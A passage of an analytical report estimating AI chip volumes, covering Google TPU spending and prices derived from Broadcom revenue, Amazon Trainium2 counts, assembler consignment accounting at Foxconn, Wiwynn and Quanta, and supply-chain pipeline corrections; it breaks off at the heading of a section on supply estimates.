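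In fiscal 2025 Broadcom's AI revenue grew 65% to $20 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. XPUs made up 65% of it in the third quarter, and the same share for the whole year gives about $13 billion. Epoch AI had no customer's spending to subtract that year, so it estimated Google's part in three ways:

- Google's capital spending rose by roughly 75%, from $52 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion.
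- Estimates that Google provided about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue imply roughly $12 billion.
- Other analysts' models give $11 billion to $13 billion.

These estimates agree, but none is strong evidence on its own. Google's capital spending also pays for buildings and Nvidia GPUs, so TPU spending may have grown at a different rate. A figure of $13 billion would leave nothing for Broadcom's other XPU customers, but Broadcom had three customers in all by the third quarter, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. The other analysts probably start from the same Broadcom revenue.

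Google spent $11.1 billion if its share was 85% and $12.4 billion if its share was 95%. The difference is enough to buy about 320,000 of Google's cheaper TPU v6e chips at $4,100 each.

### What Google pays for a TPU

Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to make, then adds Broadcom's profit. The bill of materials has four parts: the logic die, the memory, TSMC's packaging, and the remaining items, such as the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing. The price follows from the gross margin:

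price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI considers 60% the most likely margin and 50% to 65% the plausible range.

| TPU | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,000 to $3,500 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
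| v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $5,000 to $7,600 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $3,400 to $5,000 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $9,800 to $14,700 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

The prices exclude networking, which Broadcom also leaves out of its XPU revenue, so the two sides of the division match.

The v7 price is the most disputed. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. At that price, $1 billion buys 125,000 chips, 50% more than at $12,000. The firm's prices for the other three TPUs in the table are close to Epoch AI's, so its v7 figure deserves some attention. But another analyst estimated $13,000, and The Information reported $12,000.

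Broadcom's margins also make $8,000 hard to accept. If a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, a price of $8,000 leaves a margin of 31% to 43%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that XPU margins were as low as 45% to 50%, and said the AI business's margins would be fairly consistent with those of Broadcom's other chips. At a 60% margin, a v7 priced at $8,000 would cost $3,200 to make, so Epoch AI's bill of materials would have to be much too high.

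The margin could also be higher than 60%. Broadcom's whole chip business had a margin of 67% in the quarter to early August 2026, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call. (The finance chief first said 76% but corrected it later in the call.) The margin on XPUs is probably below that average, because Broadcom said their growing memory content was diluting its overall margin.

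### Which TPUs the money bought

Google doesn't disclose how its spending divides between TPU generations. In 2025, $12 billion could have bought 2.9 million v6e, 2 million v5p or 1 million v7 chips, so the estimated number of chips depends heavily on the mix.

Epoch AI infers the mix of TPU versions from launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. It understands that TPU production usually switches quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Google produces two lines of TPUs in parallel, with cheaper chips for running models and larger ones for training. The v6e replaced the v5e in the cheaper line in late 2024, while the v5p stayed in production in the training line through most of 2025, until the v7 replaced it.

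Google often starts producing a chip before announcing it, so launch dates can be a poor guide to when production began. Production of the v5e reached meaningful volumes several months before Google offered cloud customers a preview in August 2023. An analyst who counted v5e production only from the preview would assign too much of that year's money to the older v4.

A revision in January 2026 shows how much the mix of chip generations matters. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI assumed faster switches to new generations and lowered its range for Broadcom's margins. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the estimated computing power of all TPUs rose by 36%, but the number of chips rose by only about 5% and their total cost by about 3%. Assuming lower margins reduced the estimated cost of each TPU, which raised the count, but the shift to more expensive generations probably offset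 most of that rise.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025, roughly 4 million of them from TPUs, longform.social reports. Epoch AI found that this made Google the largest owner of AI computing power. If all of Google's TPUs were v7s, at about 2.3 H100 equivalents each, 4 million H100 equivalents would be 1.7 million chips. The real number must be higher, because most of the TPUs were older and weaker.

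Google has published no shipment total like Nvidia's, so Epoch AI can compare this estimate only with those of other analysts.

### Broadcom's new customers

The 2024 method worked because Google was by far Broadcom's largest XPU customer and the only buyer of TPUs. Neither condition can be relied on in 2026. Broadcom now has six XPU customers, and its AI revenue in the quarter to early August was $16.7 billion. XPUs made up 73% of that, or $12.2 billion, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025.

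Some of that money came from chips that aren't TPUs. Broadcom shipped OpenAI's first custom accelerator, Jalapeño, during the quarter and expected to start production shipments of a new Meta accelerator in the next one. Tan discussed each large customer's plans on the call but didn't break down the quarter's revenue by customer.

Google is no longer the only direct buyer of TPUs, because Anthropic now buys them too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic is the customer behind a $10 billion order for Google's TPUs. According to Statementdog's transcript, Broadcom delivered v7 TPUs in high volume to both Anthropic and Google in the quarter to August 2026. The total number of TPUs therefore no longer equals the number of chips Google owns. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google in its ownership data and planned to revisit this once Broadcom began selling to Anthropic.

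Anthropic's order also has a much higher price per chip than the $12,000 Google pays. It covers about 400,000 v7s for roughly $10 billion, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, or $25,000 per chip. Dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give 833,000 chips, more than twice the reported number. Broadcom described the order as one for racks, so the $25,000 presumably includes other equipment, and Anthropic may also pay a higher margin.

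The 400,000 chips are part of a larger deal. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, and Anthropic and Google later confirmed this. Google will apparently own the remaining 600,000 or so and rent them to Anthropic through its cloud. An ownership estimate should keep those in Google's total even though Anthropic uses them.

Google has also begun to sell TPU systems itself, recording its first sales in the second quarter of 2026 and building inventory for more, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Broadcom's revenue already includes any TPUs that Google resells, so the estimate of total TPUs sold needs no correction. But an analyst estimating Google's own stock has to subtract the systems it sells. The total also includes systems still waiting for a buyer, which Broadcom has delivered but nobody is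 using.

Broadcom no longer supplies every TPU. Google's eighth generation has one version for training, the 8t, and one for running models, the 8i. Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i in the quarter to August, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, is developing the 8t. Once MediaTek ships the 8t in volume, an estimate based only on Broadcom's revenue will miss those chips.

### TPU deliveries in 2026

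Broadcom's accounts still allow a rough estimate of how many TPUs it delivered between January and early August 2026:

1. Add up AI revenue. Broadcom earned $10.8 billion in its second fiscal quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and $16.7 billion in its third. Its forecast for the full year implies about $9 billion in the first quarter, and roughly a third of that falls in January. The total is about $30 billion.
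2. Take 65% to 73% as the XPU share: $20 billion to $22 billion.
3. Assume that TPUs made up 80% to 90% of XPU revenue: $16 billion to $20 billion.
4. Divide by $12,000 per chip: 1.3 million to 1.7 million v7s, or about 3 million to 3.8 million H100 equivalents.

The 80% to 90% in the third step is a guess, though OpenAI's chip had only started shipping and Meta's new one hadn't. The assumed price could cause a larger error. If Broadcom delivered Anthropic's entire $10 billion order in those months, that money paid for 400,000 chips, and the remaining $6 billion to $10 billion paid for only 500,000 to 830,000. The total would then fall to between 900,000 and 1.2 million v7s, or 2.1 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The true figure is probably between the two results, because Broadcom expected to speed up its shipments to Anthropic after August.

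With these deliveries added to the 4 million at the end of 2025, all TPUs sold by early August 2026 come to roughly 6 million to 8 million H100 equivalents. The estimate is also uncertain because it treats all the new chips as v7s, and some may have been v6es or the new 8i.

Forecasts of TPU production in 2026 are higher than Broadcom's expected revenue easily supports. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts for the year rose from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million, with 5 million expected in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Four million v7s at $12,000 each would cost $48 billion. Broadcom expected AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, and if XPUs made up 73% of that, they would bring in about $42 billion from all customers. The forecast could still be right if many of the TPUs are cheaper models, if MediaTek makes some of them, or if a v7 costs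 $8,000 rather than $12,000.

Broadcom's plans for later years provide another check on the price, because Tan gave them in gigawatts of data-center capacity. An analyst on the call calculated that Broadcom's outlook for fiscal 2027 and 2028 implied revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. According to Dataconomy, Anthropic's 1 million TPUs should provide just over a gigawatt. At that ratio, Broadcom's revenue would be about $11,000 to $12,000 per chip, or $8,000 to $9,000 without networking, if networking accounts for 27% of revenue.

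That appears to support the lower price for the v7. But Tan replied that customers might not deploy all of the planned capacity in those two years. If they deployed a quarter of it later, the same revenue would imply about $11,000 to $12,000 per chip without networking. Most of the chips will also be newer than the v7 and may use a different amount of power, so this test can't establish the v7's price.

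### Trainium2: from 2.5 million to 1.4 million

Amazon has no single supplier whose revenue could be used to estimate its chip production, as Broadcom's can be for Google. It owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, which does much of the work on Trainium, and it pays two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, much less than Google pays Broadcom. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000.

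In early January 2026, Epoch AI used data-center evidence to estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon reported that Trainium2 was fully subscribed "with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and in March Epoch AI replaced its estimate with that figure.

A Trainium2 does about two-thirds as many operations per second as an H100, so the 1.1 million surplus chips represented roughly 730,000 H100 equivalents. That is about 5% of the worldwide total of 15 million that Epoch AI announced the same month. The error made little difference to that total, but it seriously distorted comparisons between Amazon and Google.

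### The Project Rainier calculation

Project Rainier is a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate the number of Trainium2s at two of the project's sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. It then scaled up the total to cover Anthropic's other Trainium2s and those everyone else was using.

| Input for the end of 2025 | Central value | 90% range |
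|---|---|---|
| Trainium2s at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Trainium2s at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | Not given | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | Not given | 60% to 90% |

Using the middle of each range for the shares, the calculation is:

(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 = 1.78 million

Epoch AI's simulation draws from the full ranges and gives a median of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval.

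Epoch AI's first published estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s is hard to reproduce from these inputs. If the two sites had 1.03 million chips, they held only 41% of that total, but even the lowest shares in the table, 70% and 60%, multiply to 42%. The original estimate must have been based on lower shares, more chips at the sites or other evidence. Epoch AI also considered how many wafers went into Trainium production, but it hasn't attributed the overestimate to one assumption.

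Several different changes would bring the central calculation close to Amazon's figure:

| Change to the central calculation | Total Trainium2s |
|---|---|
| None | 1.78 million |
| Both shares at the top of their ranges | 1.35 million |
| All of Anthropic's Trainium2s at the two sites | 1.38 million |
| 500,000 chips at New Carlisle, not 714,000 | 1.41 million |
| No Trainium2s at Madison | 1.23 million |

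Anthropic's share is the least certain input, and Epoch AI calls it a rough guess. SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the only large outside user of Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own. Amazon said Trainium2 rental revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as Project Rainier came online. If rents per chip stayed the same, new capacity brought in 60% of that quarter's revenue. This suggests Rainier held most of the rented chips, but it doesn't show how many chips Amazon was using itself.

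The 85% upper limit on the two sites' share comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before these sites opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Some of that earlier capacity may have been Trainium1, although Epoch AI knows of no report that Anthropic used it. If all of the earlier capacity was Trainium1, the upper limit on the two sites' share of Trainium2s would be 100%.

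The site counts are uncertain too. Amazon confirmed nearly 500,000 chips at New Carlisle by October 2025 and planned to have 1 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimate of 714,000 assumes substantial progress in the last few months. Amazon hasn't confirmed that Madison uses Trainium2.

Epoch AI's delivery timeline suggests that the site counts were at least part of the problem. In its revised figures, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, or 750,000 by the middle of that year. It also estimates that 750,000 were already running at the two sites by then. If both figures were right, the sites would have held every Trainium2 that Amazon had received, with none left for Anthropic's earlier capacity or Amazon's own services. Either the sites held fewer chips or Amazon received more of them early on. The timeline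 is approximate, so this doesn't prove that the site counts were wrong.

A supply-chain forecast came closer to Amazon's published figure than the data-center evidence did. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times 2024 production, which implies that TSMC made another 275,000 in 2024, for a total of nearly 1.4 million. The close match may be partly luck, because the forecast was almost a year old when Amazon published its figure, and factories make chips well before data centers receive them.

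### What Amazon meant by "landed"

Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean that the chips had reached Amazon or that they were running. "Fully subscribed" suggests that customers were already using them, though customers can also reserve capacity before it is switched on. If Amazon meant running chips, its figure understates the number delivered, which is what Epoch AI counts.

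The date creates an error in the other direction. Amazon gave the number outside its quarterly financial results, so it probably describes early February 2026 rather than the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025, or about 3,500 a day. At that rate, another 124,000 would have arrived between December 31 and February 5.

If "landed" meant delivered, Amazon therefore had about 1.28 million chips at the end of 2025. If it meant running, and chips took about five weeks to go from delivery to operation, about 1.4 million had been delivered by then. A longer delay would make the delivered total higher. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

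Rounding matters less, because Amazon would probably have said so if it had reached 1.5 million. Chief executive Andy Jassy said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Whichever meaning Amazon intended, the figure leaves out Trainium2s that its manufacturing partners hadn't yet finished.

### Older chips and Trainium3

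The 1.4 million figure covers only Trainium2. For Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, estimates of 2024 volumes range from 200,000 to 1 million. A chart by SemiAnalysis supports the low figure. The high figure comes from taking the research firm Omdia's estimate of 1.3 million Amazon AI chips of all types in 2024 and subtracting roughly 300,000 Trainium2s. The older chips are about 30% as powerful as Trainium2, so even 1 million of them would provide less than a fifth of the combined computing power.

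Trainium3 is a more important omission, because Amazon is still increasing production. The chip became generally available in December 2025. In February 2026 Amazon described strong demand for it, and Jassy expected customers to commit to nearly all of the supply by the middle of the year. But neither Amazon's release nor his remarks included the number of chips. Amazon also reported that Trainium and Graviton together were bringing in more than $10 billion a year. Graviton is a general-purpose processor, so this revenue can't be used to estimate the number of Trainium3s.

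Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast included about 180,000 Trainium3s for that year. Epoch AI considered the forecast too uncertain and left Trainium3 out of its count. If the forecast was right and Amazon received all of those chips by the end of the year, leaving them out understates the combined number of Trainium2s and Trainium3s by about 11%.

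## Hardware held on manufacturing partners' books

Manufacturing partners often own the AI hardware they are working on, so it appears on their balance sheets rather than on that of the company that designed or ordered it. For example, Amazon's figure of 1.4 million excludes unfinished Trainium2s that were still on its partners' books.

An estimate of production based on deliveries is too low if it leaves out chips that a partner has made but not yet sold, a problem that mainly affects Google's and Amazon's chips. An estimate of installed chips is too high if it includes Nvidia chips that a server maker has bought but not yet built into a working rack. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different counts.

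Server makers could be holding a large number of Nvidia chips that are already counted as delivered. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales to customers based in Taiwan, many of them server makers, were $27.0 billion. If 84% of that was for compute products, weekly sales were equivalent to about 40,000 GB300s. If assembly and testing took four weeks, these companies would hold about 160,000 chips at any time.

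### One rack under buy-and-sell and consignment

Suppose a cloud company pays $3.5 million for a rack. Of this, $3 million is for Nvidia's hardware, $350,000 is for other parts and labour, and $150,000 is the assembler's gross profit.

Under buy-and-sell, the assembler buys the Nvidia hardware, holds it as inventory while it builds the rack, and then sells the whole machine to the cloud company. Under consignment, the cloud company buys the hardware from Nvidia and has it sent to the assembler, which never owns it and charges only for its own parts and work.

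| | Buy-and-sell | Consignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $3 million, from the assembler | $3 million, from the cloud company |
| Owner of the chips during assembly | Assembler | Cloud company |
| Assembler's inventory when the rack is finished | $3.35 million | $350,000 |
| Assembler's revenue | $3.5 million | $500,000 |
| Assembler's gross profit | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Assembler's gross margin | 4.3% | 30% |

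Nvidia records the same revenue in both cases, so the choice doesn't affect a chip count based on Nvidia's sales. But the choice changes the assembler's revenue by a factor of seven.

Consignment also changes which customers appear in Nvidia's accounts. If an American cloud company switches to consignment, Nvidia's revenue moves from a Taiwanese customer to an American one. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue moved the other way, which suggests that buy-and-sell was still common for Nvidia's systems.

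Real contracts are more varied than these two models. In *Foxconn navigates complex AI server trading models to maximize profitability*, Tu and Ke also list "assign" and "turnkey" arrangements. They report that assemblers often can't refuse to handle expensive components without refusing the whole order, so customers can push the cost of holding inventory onto them.

### Sales that fall while shipments rise

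An assembler that changes from one model to the other can report lower sales while it ships more racks. Suppose it ships 1,000 of the racks above in one quarter, all under buy-and-sell, and earns $3.5 billion. In the next quarter it ships 1,200, half of them under consignment:

600 × $3.5 million + 600 × $0.5 million = $2.4 billion

Shipments rose 20% and revenue fell 31%.

Foxconn does most of its assembly work on a buy-and-sell basis, but in early 2026 it began moving some server contracts to consignment, according to 聯合新聞網's *鴻海三率三升、廣達卻毛利下墜？*, a Taiwanese news report on its May earnings call. Foxconn's rotating chief executive said the change had helped push first-quarter revenue below the previous quarter's, while gross margin rose to 6.18%. The finance chief said customers mainly used consignment for servers with custom chips (ASICs), such as TPUs and Trainium. Some buyers of Nvidia's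 systems used it too, and he thought more might do so late in a product's life, when supply is more stable.

Foxconn's forecasts for that quarter show the gap between sales and shipments. It expected AI rack shipments to grow at a "high double-digit" rate from the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026). But it expected no growth in cloud revenue, because customers were consigning more of the AI servers, according to the broker KGI's *4Q25 EPS 不如預期，但利潤率較佳；2026 年 AI 伺服器成長展望正向* (2026).

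Foxconn's cloud revenue fell 8%. Consignment was only part of the reason. KGI's *持續拓展多元化 AI 客戶與產品布局* (2026) reports that revenue from networking products also fell, while AI server revenue rose. Foxconn's consumer electronics sales usually drop in the first quarter too, so its total revenue is an even weaker guide to the number of racks.

The same KGI note puts ASIC servers at just over 10% of Foxconn's AI server revenue. According to 聯合新聞網's *鴻海法說會／AI機櫃標準化？*, Chairman Young Liu had described the overall split between GPU and ASIC servers as about 80 to 20, and Foxconn's own split as close to that. Consignment could explain the difference, because Foxconn's revenue from ASIC servers leaves out their most expensive parts. The comparison is loose because Liu's ratio may refer to either the number of servers or their value.

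Quanta still bought the expensive components itself, and its gross margin fell from 6.33% to 4.78% in the same quarter, which it attributed partly to shipping more high-density server racks. It planned to begin consignment for a few projects in the second half of 2026, mainly for GPUs or costly memory. Its target of more than 100% growth in AI servers that year already accounts for the revenue it will lose to consignment. The number of racks could therefore grow faster than the target, unless higher prices per rack offset the lost revenue. Wistron was also considering a change to its sales model after expensive racks lowered its gross margin in a year of record revenue, according to Lee in *Wistron eyes sales model shift as AI server volume squeezes margins*.

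In April 2026, Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary that builds servers for cloud companies, began buying memory for certain customers as their agent and excluding the amounts from both revenue and cost (Wiwynn, 2026). Its monthly sales fell 16%, from NT$98.6 billion in March to NT$82.7 billion in April. Borecraft's *AI server ODMs are running into awkward math*, a blog post that summarises press reports, attributes the drop to the accounting change and claims that rack shipments rose.

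However, the monthly figures in Wiwynn's *Investors* (2026) show similar drops before the change. Sales fell 26% from March to April in 2025 and 17% in 2024. The fall in April 2026 was therefore normal for the time of year and isn't good evidence of how much revenue the new treatment removed.

Gross profit gives a better indication, because removing the same amount from revenue and cost leaves it unchanged.

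| Wiwynn, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | NT$276.5 billion | NT$278.2 billion | +1% |
| Gross profit | NT$20.9 billion | NT$25.8 billion | +23% |
| Gross margin | 7.6% | 9.3% | +1.7 points |

If the gross margin had stayed at its first-quarter level, the second quarter's gross profit would have implied revenue of about NT$341 billion. The new accounting treatment could therefore have reduced reported revenue by as much as NT$63 billion, nearly a fifth of that. The reduction was probably smaller, because Wiwynn also earned more in engineering fees for a new product that quarter, and these fees raise profit without adding racks.

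### Bill-and-hold sales

In a bill-and-hold sale, the customer buys finished goods but the seller temporarily keeps them on its premises. US accounting rules allow the seller to record revenue before shipping if there is a genuine reason for the arrangement, such as a request from the customer. The goods must also be ready to ship, and the seller must have set them aside and be unable to use them or sell them to anyone else.

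A cloud company might want such an arrangement if its racks were ready before its data center had power. The seller would remove the racks from its reported inventory while they were still in its warehouse, and a count based on revenue would treat them as delivered. An analyst could correct for this only if the seller disclosed the arrangement, because an ordinary sale changes revenue and inventory in the same way.

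### The missing adjustment for Google and Amazon

Epoch AI adjusts its production estimates for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories but not for Google's or Amazon's, because partners hold Google's and Amazon's finished chips. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI gave different reasons, arguing that Google and Amazon put their chips straight into use, so finished stock doesn't build up, and that AI hardware is hard to separate from the rest of their large balance sheets. But even if a chip goes into use as soon as it arrives, it has already spent weeks in a partner's factory.

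To allow for those weeks, Epoch AI estimates the next quarter's deliveries and assumes that partners had started work on many of the chips before the quarter began. For Amazon, it extends the growth in Trainium2 deliveries during 2025:

| Quarter | Trainium2s delivered |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 210,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 250,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 290,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 335,000 |
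| First quarter of 2026 (projected) | 390,000 |

Deliveries grew about 17% a quarter. A regression, a projection from the average growth rate and a comparison with Amazon's planned capital spending all gave estimates of about 390,000 chips for early 2026. Epoch AI allows for an error of 30% either way. It treats all of these chips as Trainium2s, although partners had begun making some Trainium3s. For Google, it converts Broadcom's revenue forecast into 441,000 TPUs for the same quarter, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

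The number of chips in the pipeline at any time follows from the delivery rate. Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025. If each spent eight weeks between the start of packaging and delivery, the average number in the pipeline was:

1.1 million × 8 ÷ 52 = about 170,000

A count of deliveries misses all of these chips. The correction to an estimate of the year's production is the change in the pipeline over the year, as it is for inventory. Adding the full 170,000 would overstate production, because some of the chips delivered in 2025 were already in the pipeline when the year began. The table shows the correction for deliveries of 1.1 million.

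| Pipeline at the start | Pipeline at the end | Production | Error from using deliveries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 170,000 | 1.1 million | None |
| 85,000 | 170,000 | 1.185 million | 7% too low |
| 140,000 | 260,000 | 1.22 million | 10% too low |
| 170,000 | 85,000 | 1.015 million | 8% too high |

A large pipeline causes no error in estimates of annual production if its size stays the same. If the pipeline grows, the estimate is too low, and if it shrinks, the estimate is too high.

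Epoch AI assumes that two-thirds of the packaging for a quarter's deliveries happens in the quarter before. The 210,000 chips delivered in early 2025 therefore put 140,000 in the pipeline at the end of 2024, and the 390,000 projected for early 2026 put 260,000 there a year later. Epoch AI's method already adds the difference, about 120,000 chips, to 2025 production. The projection has a 30% margin of error, so the addition could be anywhere from 42,000 to 198,000.

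The method misses stock beyond the normal eight weeks, such as memory that a partner bought early or finished chips not yet installed in servers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it probably underestimates what Google and Amazon consumed, particularly in memory, because partners may have built up stocks for the newest TPU and Trainium chips. Some of the missed stock could be in the component supply that Epoch AI doesn't assign to any of the designers it tracks.

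In January 2026, Nvidia's raw materials included enough memory for about 330,000 B300s, or roughly three weeks of sales at the following quarter's pace. If Amazon's partners also held enough for three weeks of Trainium2 deliveries at the projected pace, their memory stock would cover 90,000 chips. There is no direct evidence that they held that much, and they may order memory differently from Nvidia.

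These errors matter more for Amazon than for the worldwide total. A pipeline of 260,000 Trainium2s is nearly a fifth of the 1.4 million that Amazon reported. But it amounts to only about 170,000 H100 equivalents, less than 1% of the roughly 20 million in Epoch AI's worldwide total.

### Looking for the chips in Broadcom's and Foxconn's accounts

Broadcom owns finished TPUs until it sells them, so its inventory should contain some of the missing chips. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, so $1 billion of finished v7s would be about 200,000 chips. But Broadcom's inventory balance doesn't separate TPUs from its networking chips, its other semiconductors and the accelerators it makes for several customers besides Google.

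Epoch AI faces the same problem with AMD, whose GPUs it assumes make up 15% to 70% of inventory. If TPUs made up the same share of Broadcom's inventory, each $1 billion of inventory would represent 30,000 to 140,000 v7s. Half-built chips would widen the range further. A rise in Broadcom's inventory could also come entirely from another customer's accelerator, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño before its first shipments.

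Assemblers' inventories omit consigned chips. Foxconn's ASIC servers are mostly consigned, which reduces its inventory and the cash it needs, according to 方 in *鴻海第三季交付新機櫃 全年AI出貨倍數成長*. A consigned TPU in a Foxconn factory is in neither Foxconn's inventory nor Broadcom's, because Google already owns it, but it counts as delivered because Broadcom's revenue includes it. An analyst who added Foxconn's inventory to the delivered stock would double-count Nvidia chips under buy-and-sell.

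Foxconn's cash flow gives a rough idea of how much money its growth ties up. Its operations used about $3.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, even as profits rose, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026). Its earnings per share imply a profit of about $5.7 billion over the same months, so inventory, unpaid invoices and other items absorbed roughly $9.5 billion more than suppliers' credit provided.

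That would pay for about 220,000 GB300s at $43,000 each, but it can't be converted directly into a number of chips. Customers may already have received much of the hardware but not yet paid for it, and some of the money was probably tied up in phones and other products. The number of chips in stock could also have grown by more than 220,000 if Foxconn hadn't yet paid Nvidia for them.

### What monthly sales can reveal

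Taiwanese companies publish their sales every month, so assemblers' figures arrive well before Nvidia's quarterly results. Denar's *„Foxconn“ забележа раст од 52 отсто на месечната продажба*, a Macedonian report based on Bloomberg, says investors watch Foxconn's sales as an indicator of AI demand. Foxconn's August 2026 sales rose 52% from a year earlier to NT$921.8 billion. But Bloomberg's analysts point out that Foxconn's large consumer electronics business makes growth in AI servers show up less in its total sales.

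Foxconn's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$3.02 trillion, of which cloud and networking products made up 54%, consumer electronics 29%, computers 12%, and components and other products 5% (黃, 2026, *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修*). The cloud and networking share includes ordinary servers and network equipment as well as AI racks.

KGI's estimates for the first quarter can help to separate them. Servers made up about 90% of cloud revenue, and AI servers about 70% of server revenue. If those shares still held in the third quarter, the calculation is:

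$91.7 billion × 0.54 × 0.90 × 0.70 = about $31 billion of AI server revenue

At $3.5 million per rack, $31 billion is about 8,900 racks, or 640,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. If customers consigned a quarter of the racks and Foxconn earned only $500,000 on each of those, its average revenue per rack would be $2.75 million, and the same $31 billion would represent about 11,300 racks, or more than 800,000 GPUs. Foxconn doesn't report the consigned share, so we can't tell from its monthly or quarterly sales which count is closer. Both counts also treat ASIC servers as Nvidia racks.

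Wiwynn's sales are easier to interpret because it sells mainly to data centers, but they don't closely follow Nvidia's either. Wiwynn's sales were NT$482 billion from August to October 2026, which nearly matches Nvidia's third fiscal quarter. They rose 54% from the previous three months, while Nvidia's revenue rose 20%. Wiwynn may have won orders from other assemblers, sold more servers without Nvidia chips, or finished racks with chips it had received earlier.

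The last possibility fits the jump in Nvidia's sales to Taiwanese customers in the quarter to July. If many of those chips were still at assemblers in July, the assemblers' sales should have risen over the following months. Wiwynn's revenue was 56% higher in the third calendar quarter than in the second, and Foxconn's was 19% higher. But demand was growing anyway, and neither company says how many of its racks used chips from earlier deliveries.

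Adding up several assemblers' sales can also count the same business twice. Wistron's consolidated revenue for 2025 was NT$2,187 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Wistron Announces Q3 Financial Results*. This already includes Wiwynn's NT$951 billion, so adding the two would overstate their combined sales by 43%. The total also counts boards or trays twice if one assembler sells them to another, because the price of the finished rack includes their cost.

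### Nvidia's plan to supply finished trays

Nvidia may be changing who owns its chips during assembly. Lee and Hsiao's *Nvidia to centralize AI server assembly with select manufacturers* reports that Nvidia plans to tighten its control of assembly and have Wistron's group, Quanta and Foxconn do the work. Related reports say that, starting with Vera Rubin, Nvidia could supply complete compute trays, the units inside a rack that hold the processors and their cooling. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) says these trays probably account for about 90% of a server's cost. Other partners would mainly install them in racks. Wistron responded that it was still handling the work and didn't expect a major impact.

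If Nvidia keeps ownership until a tray is finished, chips in the three firms' factories will stay in Nvidia's inventory instead of moving to theirs, and Nvidia will record revenue later. Suppose it sells 1.4 million GPUs a quarter and the change delays each sale by two weeks. About 215,000 GPUs would then move from the first affected quarter's sales into the next quarter's. If factories made as many GPUs as before, an analyst who looked only at revenue would wrongly conclude that production had slowed.

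The price per GPU would also need adjusting, because Nvidia's revenue and inventory would include more cooling parts, connectors and assembly work. If the three firms instead bought the chips and resold them inside the trays, the chips would stay on those firms' books during assembly, as they do under buy-and-sell.

Standard designs could also reduce the number of chips held at assemblers. Foxconn's chairman expects them to shorten the time between a chip's release and the launch of a complete rack, and to speed up the company's turnover. At 40,000 GB300s a week, cutting assembly from four weeks to three would move about 40,000 chips out of the factories sooner, without increasing Nvidia's sales.

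## Checking chip counts against packaging and memory capacity

Every AI chip needs silicon, packaging and memory, and only a few companies make each of them. If an estimated number of chips would have needed more of any one of these than factories could supply, the estimate must be too high. Epoch AI checks its own sales model this way, according to its *AI chip components documentation*. It multiplies the estimated number of chips by the amount of each component per chip, then compares the totals with estimates of world supply. The comparison covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

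### Three estimates of supply

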